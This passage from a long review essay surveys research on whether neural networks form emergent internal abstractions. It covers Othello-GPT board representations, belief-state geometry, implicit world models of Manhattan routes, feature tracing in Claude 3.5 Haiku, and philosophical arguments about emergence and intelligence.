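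Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of arbitrary symbols standing for squares, so the data didn't state that A4 is next to B4 or that discs have colours. After training, the move the network rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because a second network, trained only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, still chose an illegal move only 0.02% of the time.

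The researchers then trained probes to read the state of each square (black, white or empty) from the activations. The best nonlinear probe got 1.7% of squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained network. Linear probes always got at least 20% wrong. The nonlinear probe may therefore have computed the board state itself instead of reading it from the activations, a possibility that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises.

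Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. The earlier linear probes had been trained to predict colour. Let $r$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The product $rt$ is then 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. No weighted sum of $r$ and $t$ gives their product, so a linear probe can't read the colour even if both numbers are present. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty" instead, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%.

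High accuracy can be misleading here, because one can guess much of the board without working out any flips. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the linear probe with a baseline, the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The probe closed 92% of the gap between this baseline and a perfect score, so the activations contain the results of the flips.

The Othello-GPT result also holds for other model designs. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. Using an unsupervised method, they recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy and found that the models had learned similar board features. These findings, like all probing results, are correlational.

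### Changing the board changes the moves

To test whether the board state decoded by the probe affected the network's moves, Li and colleagues took a game in progress and adjusted the network's activations until the probe's output showed one disc with its colour changed. They let the network finish its calculation and compared its top moves with the legal moves on the edited board. Across 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missing legal moves and illegal ones. Without the change to its activations, it would have averaged 2.68 errors on the same edited boards.

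They repeated this with 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, and the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without the edit. These boards rule out the simplest kind of codebook, because nobody could have looked up the right activations from a real game.

Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding one vector to the activations $x$ in each layer:

$$x' = x + \alpha v.$$

Here $v$ is the direction that the linear probe associates with a board state such as "D3 is mine", and $\alpha$ sets the size of the edit. Flipping a disc this way gave 0.10 errors per position, and erasing one gave 0.02, compared with about 2.7 without the edit. The same $v$ is used in every game, but the moves that become legal depend on the other discs, so the edit can't work just by making a fixed set of moves more likely. Later layers have to combine the changed square with the rest of the board.

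This is strong evidence that the network's representation of the board causally affects its predictions, and it makes the doubts of Krakauer and colleagues on this point look excessive. However, Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers at once, because editing too few hardly changed those predictions.

From about the 30th move onwards, however, the network often had the right set of legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board. This was still true when Nanda and colleagues required only 90% of the squares to be correct, or only the discs that made each legal move possible. The network must therefore have another way to find legal moves without the complete board late in the game, when few squares are empty and simple clues may be enough. Edits to the board at that stage still worked nearly as well as before, with 0.11 errors against 1.99, so the network also continues to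 use the board.

### Does the network compute the board with an algorithm or a pile of rules?

A 2024 research report, *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, argues that an eight-layer transformer keeps track of the Othello board by combining many local rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is usually but not always right. The model has too few layers to start with the four discs and apply each move in turn, as a person would, because a game can last up to 60 moves.

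Under one of these rules, if someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to the opponent. The rule is wrong when B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers correct the mistake. Other rules find legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns of discs that make a particular move legal, and the researchers found 610 neurons (single units) that each detect one or more patterns for a single move with high accuracy. Together, such neurons in three of the layers covered 75% of the patterns. Some neurons mainly track how many moves the players have made, which helps because corner squares are rarely playable early on.

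Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) followed this up in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* by fitting a small decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts how active its neuron will be from the answers to at most four questions about the board. In the layer they highlight, trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced well-explained neurons with their trees, but its accuracy fell sharply when they removed those neurons instead.

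They also tried switching off only the neurons for one pattern on one square. For squares outside the central area, the probability of a move to that square fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases when that pattern made the move legal, but in only 0.8% when a different pattern did. The neurons therefore do what their rules describe. But even when that pattern made the move legal, the move kept more than 1% of its original probability in over 90% of cases, so the network must also have other ways of identifying it as legal.

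The critique mainly challenges the claim that the abstraction compresses what the network does. Describing the board takes only about 101 bits, since it has 64 squares with three possible states each, while a layer's activations at each move consist of 512 numbers. But an effective theory also needs rules for how the board changes and which moves it allows, and a list of thousands of local rules is much longer than the rules of Othello.

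One reader pointed out in a comment on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that a long list can still have a short description. A computer running an ordinary program for finding legal moves also makes a long series of local checks, and if it made them all at once, nobody would see an algorithm in them. All 1,036 patterns follow from the single rule about trapped discs. The exceptions are harder to compress, such as a rule that misfires and the later rules that correct its errors. The researchers say they can't rule out a single succinct algorithm alongside the heuristics.

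Heuristics would also make the network less reliable in new cases, since a rule that is usually right will fail in some rare positions. The researchers suggest this might explain why 0.01% of the network's moves are illegal, but they had not yet examined those errors.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello, the moves so far determine the board exactly, but many other sequences are generated by a hidden state, and even a perfect observer can only assign probabilities to the possible states. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) asked whether a transformer represents those probabilities.

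Suppose a machine repeats a cycle of three steps. It prints 0, then 1, then a random digit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An observer who sees only the digits starts by giving each step a 1/3 probability of being next. If the observer then sees a 0, it is twice as likely to be the fixed 0 as a random one. The machine will therefore print its fixed 1 next with probability 2/3, and its fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the next digit is 1, the observer knows that the 0 was the fixed one and that a random digit comes next.

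A belief state is this set of probabilities for the hidden state, given everything observed so far. If $\eta$ is the present belief, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability of printing $x$ and moving from each hidden state to each other one, then after seeing $x$ the belief becomes

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}}.$$

The denominator, in which $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Like the predictive states of Rosas and colleagues, belief states contain all the information from the past that helps predict the future.

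A belief also contains more than a forecast of the next digit. After seeing 01, the observer knows the next digit is random. After seeing 10, the observer thinks the machine is equally likely to print its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. Both beliefs give each digit a 50% chance of coming next, but they differ about the digits after that. For instance, after 01, the digit after next is certain to be 0.

With three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. For Mess3, one of the processes Shai and colleagues studied, the theory predicts that the possible beliefs form a fractal. They trained a transformer on this process and used linear regression to look for the triangle in its 64-number activations. The points formed the predicted fractal. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but it disappeared when they shuffled the beliefs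 among the inputs, so the regression had not created the pattern.

The fractal is less surprising because in Mess3 the next-token probabilities nearly determine the belief, so a network that predicts the next token well must represent something similar anyway. Another process, RRXOR, generates two random binary digits and then a third that is 1 if exactly one of them was 1. It is a better test because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next digit. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than distances between next-digit predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$). The network had therefore kept distinctions that matter only for predicting later digits. No single layer contained the full set of beliefs, which Shai and colleagues found only when they combined the activations of all layers.

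Belief states compress the past and predict the future, and the regression also worked on inputs it was not fitted to. But the evidence that the network uses these representations is only correlational, and Shai and colleagues state that they did not directly test whether it uses them to update its beliefs. A researcher could test this by changing the activations so that they encode the belief after 10 instead of the belief after 01, then checking whether the later predictions change as the formula requires. Others ran a similar test with the Othello board.

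It is also unclear how far the result extends. The processes had three to five hidden states, but for a board game or natural language, the beliefs would have more dimensions than the activations do. A network would have to keep a simplified version of them, and the theory doesn't yet predict which parts it would drop.

### Good routes without a coherent map

A network can appear to have learned the world underlying its data without having done so. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because columns are rarely full.

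Vafa and colleagues therefore looked at longer continuations. Their compression criterion requires the network to allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, which is close to screening off. Their distinction criterion applies when two histories lead to different states. If a continuation is valid from only one of those states, the network should allow it after the history that leads to that state and not after the other.

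They trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a series of turns such as "north" or "east". The street map had 4,580 intersections. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. A perfect score on every measure is 1.

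| Training routes | Valid next turn | Location read by a probe | Compression | Distinction (precision) | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real, and recall is the share of real distinctions that it makes. All three networks had learned the map by the usual tests. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. But its predictions often depended on how it had reached an intersection, when only the intersection and the destination should matter.

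The consequences showed up when the researchers forced detours by randomly replacing the network's choice of turn with the valid turn it rated least likely. Without detours, the network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of its journeys. This fell to 66% when detours replaced 1% of its turns, and to 6% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still completed about half its journeys when detours replaced three-quarters of its turns.

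Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the routes that the random-walk network generated. The map included streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over neighbouring streets. Random errors don't explain this, because when they added errors at the same rate to correct routes, the resulting map was much closer to the real one.

The compression score is stricter than it sounds, though. Two routes to the same state should allow the same continuations, so a single false difference gives that pair a score of zero. A continuation counts as allowed if the network gives each turn a probability above 1%, so a pair can fail because one turn is rated at 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes such thresholds as sensitive and proposes a method without them. Vafa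 and colleagues also tried other thresholds and rules, and the detour results don't depend on the threshold. The random-walk network probably has a better map than its score of 0.50 suggests, but the other two clearly don't have a usable one.

Othello-GPT trained on random games did well on the same two measures, compression and distinction, and kept playing legal moves whatever detours the researchers imposed. A second network, which Li and colleagues had trained on about 110,000 championship games, did badly on both and failed as soon as it met a detour. A likely reason is that expert games, like shortest routes, cover only a narrow part of what is possible, though the championship network also had far less data.

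### Can a network apply what it has learned to a new task?

An abstraction should also help with tasks other than the one that produced it. Newton's laws explain the planets' orbits, and we can also use them to calculate how strongly the Sun pulls on each planet. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer could also get from orbits to forces. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and it predicted positions almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

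They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, using the true force at 1% of points in our solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor. In a larger version with thousands of simulated solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance. The program found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, including one proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not depend on distance. The program found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

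The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun. The network could therefore infer very little about that mass from a list of positions, although the force is proportional to it. This doesn't explain why distance is missing from some of the formulas, since the network could have worked it out from the positions. But the original task also didn't require Newton's laws. The simulated planets didn't pull on one another, so each one followed a fixed ellipse, and the geometry of ellipses was enough. The result shows that the network didn't apply a Newtonian abstraction to a new task, but it may have had some other compact description of an orbit.

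Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They randomly labeled every board 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and looked at the labels it predicted for other games. If the network had learned to work from the board, it would give the same label to two games that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer without the Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on Othello didn't improve either score.

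This doesn't contradict the edits to Othello-GPT. The activations can represent the board, and later layers can use it to choose moves, while further training still relies on something else. Predicting random labels is also an unnatural task, since similar boards don't have similar labels. But the networks that scored better on this test also tended to do better on more natural tasks, such as judging which player has more discs.

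The networks were more likely to mistakenly give two different boards the same label if the same moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves. The set of legal moves is a coarse-grained variable, and it is all that is needed to predict the next move in a random game. But it doesn't screen off the full board, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different ones after the next turn.

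### Large language models

Researchers who study language models rarely have a known board or map to compare the models with, which Singh and colleagues give as a reason to keep working on Othello. Small logic puzzles are an exception. Vafa and colleagues gave eight language models statements about who sits where in a row of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the statements fixed the arrangement. But a model should also accept the same further statements after any two sets of statements that leave the same arrangements possible, and GPT-4 scored only 0.21 on this measure. The highest score was 0.53, from Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones might do better. The test also measures only the models' answers, so it can't show what variables they use internally.

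In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), the Anthropic researchers whom Krakauer and colleagues quote studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024. They approximated parts of the model with a network of "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable concept, and traced how the features affected one another for a given prompt. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active and the model answered "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The model was therefore using an intermediate variable to produce its answer, much as in the Othello edits. The researchers also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so the answer didn't depend only on the Texas features.

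Researchers also found concepts that a model shares across languages. When they asked it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, many of the same features represented smallness and the idea of opposites in all three languages, while separate features determined the language of the answer. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with those for "synonym", the model gave a synonym in each language. Working in three languages is a harder test of whether a variable applies to new cases than working in a single kind of sentence.

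Their evidence on compression is much less favourable. The method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations left out much of the calculation. Krakauer and colleagues take the size of the full causal graph as a sign that language models do "more with more". They compare the models to a huge collection of calculators, whereas a mathematician explains many things with a few ideas. Othello-GPT suggests a less drastic reading, since it uses a compact representation of the board even though it apparently computes that representation with many local rules. Nobody has yet shown how much of a large language model's behaviour such compact variables account for.

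## Can a structure produced by training count as emergent?

A structure produced by training can reasonably count as emergent if it passes the same tests as any other abstraction. Some complexity scientists hesitate to accept this because training adjusts every parameter towards a goal that people chose, whereas water and magnets organise themselves without such a goal.

### Knowledge-out and knowledge-in

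Krakauer and colleagues divide emergent phenomena by where their complexity comes from. In a "knowledge-out" system, simple parts that follow simple rules produce complex order. Quartz, for example, repeats a unit of three silicon and six oxygen atoms, and squeezing the crystal produces a voltage across it. No single atom does this, and no designer or selection process arranged the atoms in natural quartz to do it.

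In a "knowledge-in" system, the order comes from a complex environment. Examples include organisms, economies and large language models, which extract facts and rules from a huge body of text. Adaptation can also change the parts of such a system individually. Each of the billions of parameters in a trained network has its own value, whereas the silicon atoms in a quartz crystal are interchangeable.

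The biologist Stuart Newman draws a related contrast between "generic" and "genetic" structures. A generic structure forms in any material with the right physical properties, while a genetic one depends on information that evolution has accumulated.

Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems can show emergence, provided that researchers identify both the coarse-grained property and the local mechanisms that produce it.

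### The engineering objection

Their main doubt about trained networks can be put as an argument:

1. Training adjusts every parameter so that the network produces the desired behaviour.
2. If a process sets every part of a system to produce some behaviour, that behaviour is engineered.
3. Engineered behaviour is not emergent.

On this view, a sudden improvement does not strengthen the case for emergence, because a program also starts working suddenly when somebody writes its last missing loop. Krakauer and colleagues add that the case weakens as the training text contains more information about the world. At the extreme, a model would have an internal variable for every detail of its environment and no coarse-graining.

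The third step is doubtful because engineered systems also screen off detail, as Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge. A pocket calculator adds correctly whatever its individual electrons are doing. It meets their minimum requirement for emergence, and they would exclude it only because of its history. But history seems a poor reason to exclude a property. Factories grow quartz for watches because it produces a voltage when squeezed. Although that property is now a target of design, a factory crystal works the same way as a natural one.

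One could reply that a factory does not position each atom, whereas training sets each parameter. This objection is stronger, but it conflicts with some of the examples that Krakauer and colleagues accept as emergent. Flocking is compatible with it, because every bird follows the same few rules, such as keeping its distance and matching its neighbours' direction. Visual receptive fields are harder to reconcile with it. Some cells respond most to a bright spot with a dark surround, and in the model they cite, this pattern results from maximising the information shared between cells. That is optimisation of a numerical objective, much like training a network.

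Associative memory is the clearest counterexample. A Hopfield network with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 connections, and a formula sets each one from the patterns to be stored. The network can then restore a damaged pattern, although, as McKenzie points out, nobody explicitly programs the error correction. It can store only about 140 patterns, or 0.14 per neuron. Beyond that, it tends to settle into states unrelated to any stored pattern. This limit arises from interference among all the patterns and does not appear in the formula for a single connection.

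The first step is also incomplete, because training lowers the loss, which does not specify an internal representation. Othello-GPT's loss depended only on its predicted moves, not on how it represented the board. A network that learns modular addition could fit its training examples by memorising them, but after grokking it computes the answers using waves. The objection is therefore stronger against an emergent capability, which training may target directly, than against an abstraction. Even so, the objective could determine an abstraction indirectly if no other representation performed as well.

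Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer offer another reply in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025). They argue that language-model research used to be engineering, in which people stacked building blocks, but that researchers now search finished models for behaviours that support uses nobody had imagined. This shows that developers can't foresee everything they build, but training may still have determined those behaviours.

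### Does the structure come from the data or the network?

If networks with different architectures and random seeds all form the same internal variable, the cause could equally be the networks' own dynamics or the data they share.

Biologists face a similar problem with convergent evolution. McKenzie quotes Philip Ball's observation that people often take the repeated evolution of flat, thin wings as a sign that the physics of flight requires them. McKenzie also quotes Johnston and colleagues, who explain that symmetric structures are prevalent because they take less information to encode, so random mutations produce them more often. The first explanation attributes convergence to the environment, and the second to the process that generates new forms.

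*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) surveys evidence that networks with different starting values, widths, architectures and tasks learn similar representations. It points out that if these representations mainly reflect the data, researchers who study networks may ultimately be studying the data. Separating the influence of the data from that of the network requires varying each while keeping the other fixed.

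Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, did part of this with a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In one task, the network receives two rearrangements of five objects, $a$ and $b$, and has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as both together. There are 120 possible answers. By their analysis, the network represents each rearrangement by a matrix $\rho$, multiplies the matrices for $a$ and $b$, and scores each possible answer $c$ by

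$$\mathrm{tr}\,\rho(abc^{-1}),$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$, and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. The score is highest when $c$ is the right answer, because $abc^{-1}$ then leaves everything in place. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the score becomes $2\cos(w(a+b-c))$, the same wave that Nanda and colleagues had found earlier.

The task with five objects has six useful sets of matrices. In the main run, the network used only two. It learned the first at around epoch 250 and the second at around epoch 50,000. The first records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps. Together, the two sets explained about 85% of the variation in the network's scores, and removing the remaining variation did not hurt its performance. All the networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied used the same general method, but which sets they learned, how many,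 and in what order varied with the random seed.

The mathematics of the task therefore seems to provide a set of possible solutions, and the random starting values influence which ones a network learns. So the data do not fully determine the structure, although they may well determine which solutions are possible.

For larger networks, the evidence points more towards the data. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared how 162 models grouped 22,248 photographs of objects. They broke each model's groupings down into 50 dimensions and scored how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, compared with about 0.84 for repeated runs of the same model. Human raters could usually match the most widely shared dimensions to recognisable concepts, such as animals or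 food, but could not interpret 78% of the least shared ones.

Untrained networks scored near the bottom, so the shared dimensions come from training. Differences in architecture, training objective and dataset did not explain which dimensions were shared. The data could still be the cause, because all the datasets consist of pictures of the same world, which contains animals and food. Dimensions specific to one model contributed as much to its groupings as the shared ones did, so the models had only partly converged.

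Networks can also behave alike while differing inside. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared 20 pairs of networks that had different training histories and then went through the same further training. Within 10,000 updates, 16 pairs matched in accuracy, but the networks in these pairs still had measurably different internal representations and disagreed on about 3% of examples. Longer training might have removed the difference, but over this period, training for the same behaviour did not produce the same representation. *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018) had already found that networks with the same architecture but different starting values were less alike than expected, though it left open whether the measure had understated their similarity.

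Training networks on data that several structures fit equally well would give better evidence. If the networks consistently learned the same structure, the preference would have to come from their architecture or training. Zhao and colleagues' grammar task came close, but other sentences in the training data favoured the grammatical rule over the one based on word order.

The answer matters more for a claim that a network organised itself, as the atoms in quartz do, than for a claim of abstraction. The rules of Othello determine the board after each move, but a network trained on the game still had to form a representation of the board and use it.

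### Is emergence the absence of a derivation?

In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, Havlík (2025) argues that the abilities of deep networks are genuinely emergent, whether or not they appear suddenly. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but he holds that there is no analytical way to get from the neurons to the model's abilities or back. The only way to find out what a network will be able to do is to train it.

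Havlík borrows this idea from the philosopher Mark Bedau, who calls a system weakly emergent if its large-scale states can be derived only by simulation. This requires more than people failing to predict those states, because there must be no other way to derive them. Havlík does not prove that no other derivation exists. He sometimes claims that finding one is impossible in practice and sometimes that it is impossible in principle, and the difficulty of finding one depends partly on what people currently know.

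Researchers do have derivations for some networks. Physicists have calculated when the binary perceptron generalises perfectly and how many patterns a Hopfield network can store. If emergence required the absence of a derivation, the Hopfield network's memory would not be emergent, although Havlík presents Hopfield's work as a forerunner of his own view.

Bedau's criterion also includes too much. One generally has to run an untrained network with random parameters to find out how it will respond to an input, yet such a network has no interesting organisation. Krakauer and colleagues look for almost the opposite, a short description that lets people predict a system without simulating every part. A system could satisfy both conditions, since a large-scale theory can work before anyone derives it from the parts, as the gas laws did before physicists could explain them in terms of molecules.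 But only the successful large-scale theory would be evidence of abstraction.

Havlík also cites a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing a single initial weight by about $10^{-10}$ can have as much effect as re-randomizing all of them. He takes such sensitivity as a sign of complex dynamics. However, networks that differ in detail often reach similar accuracy. If networks share an ability despite those differences, a theory of the ability can ignore the differences. That is a better reason to call the ability emergent than the sensitivity is.

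### Emergent capability and emergent intelligence

Krakauer and colleagues accept that language models may have emergent capabilities, but think nobody has shown that they have emergent intelligence. By this they mean using coarse-grained ideas internally to solve a broad range of problems quickly and with little effort, which they summarize as "less is more". People often connect these ideas by analogy. For example, someone who understands that doubling the distance cuts gravity to a quarter can apply the same idea to electric forces and sound, which also follow the inverse-square law. By contrast, a calculator has many capabilities but can't adapt any of its methods to a new kind of problem.

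Krakauer and colleagues also argue that instruction can quickly change internal structure. In experiments where people and monkeys learned associations between arbitrary symbols, the activity of neurons in the hippocampus came to represent which of two sets of associations applied. Monkeys needed laborious training to develop this structure, but a few words of explanation could produce it in a person within minutes. Krakauer and colleagues write that nobody has demonstrated this effect of instruction in a language model. In-context learning changes how a model behaves, but their claim concerns internal structure. Researchers could test it by explaining a rule to one copy of a model, training another copy on examples of the rule, and comparing their activations.

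Kilov (2026), in *Emergence is Overrated*, replies that most human intelligence would fail this standard too. In a study by Gick and Holyoak, people read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. They then had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the surrounding tissue. The same approach works if weak rays are sent from several directions at once, but in one experiment only 3 of 15 people found this solution without a hint. Experts can be just as inflexible. Chess masters largely lose their advantage in remembering positions when the pieces are placed at random, and expert bridge players found it harder than novices to adapt to arbitrary changes in the rules.

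Kilov concludes that people mostly accumulate specialised patterns, so a machine made of millions of narrow experts, an "archipelago", could also count as generally intelligent. His evidence is a good reason not to treat the inverse-square law as typical of human thought. But he accepts that cases like that law are emergent intelligence and that the archipelago would lack it, so his disagreement is mainly about what should count as intelligence.

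Some of his evidence even supports Krakauer and colleagues. When Gick and Holyoak told people to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the tumour problem in one experiment, and 76% found a complete or partial solution in another. People rarely noticed the analogy unprompted, but they could often apply it after a short instruction. Krakauer and colleagues emphasise this ability.

Their definition is also difficult to apply because it combines economy of ideas with economy of energy. A network could reuse one abstraction across many tasks and still use a lot of power, while a narrow calculator uses very little. To test whether a network does "more with less", researchers should therefore measure the reuse of its internal variables separately from its energy use. They can do this by changing one variable and checking whether the answers to several tasks change as predicted. Anthropic's researchers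 did this on a small scale when they replaced the features for "opposite" in three languages.
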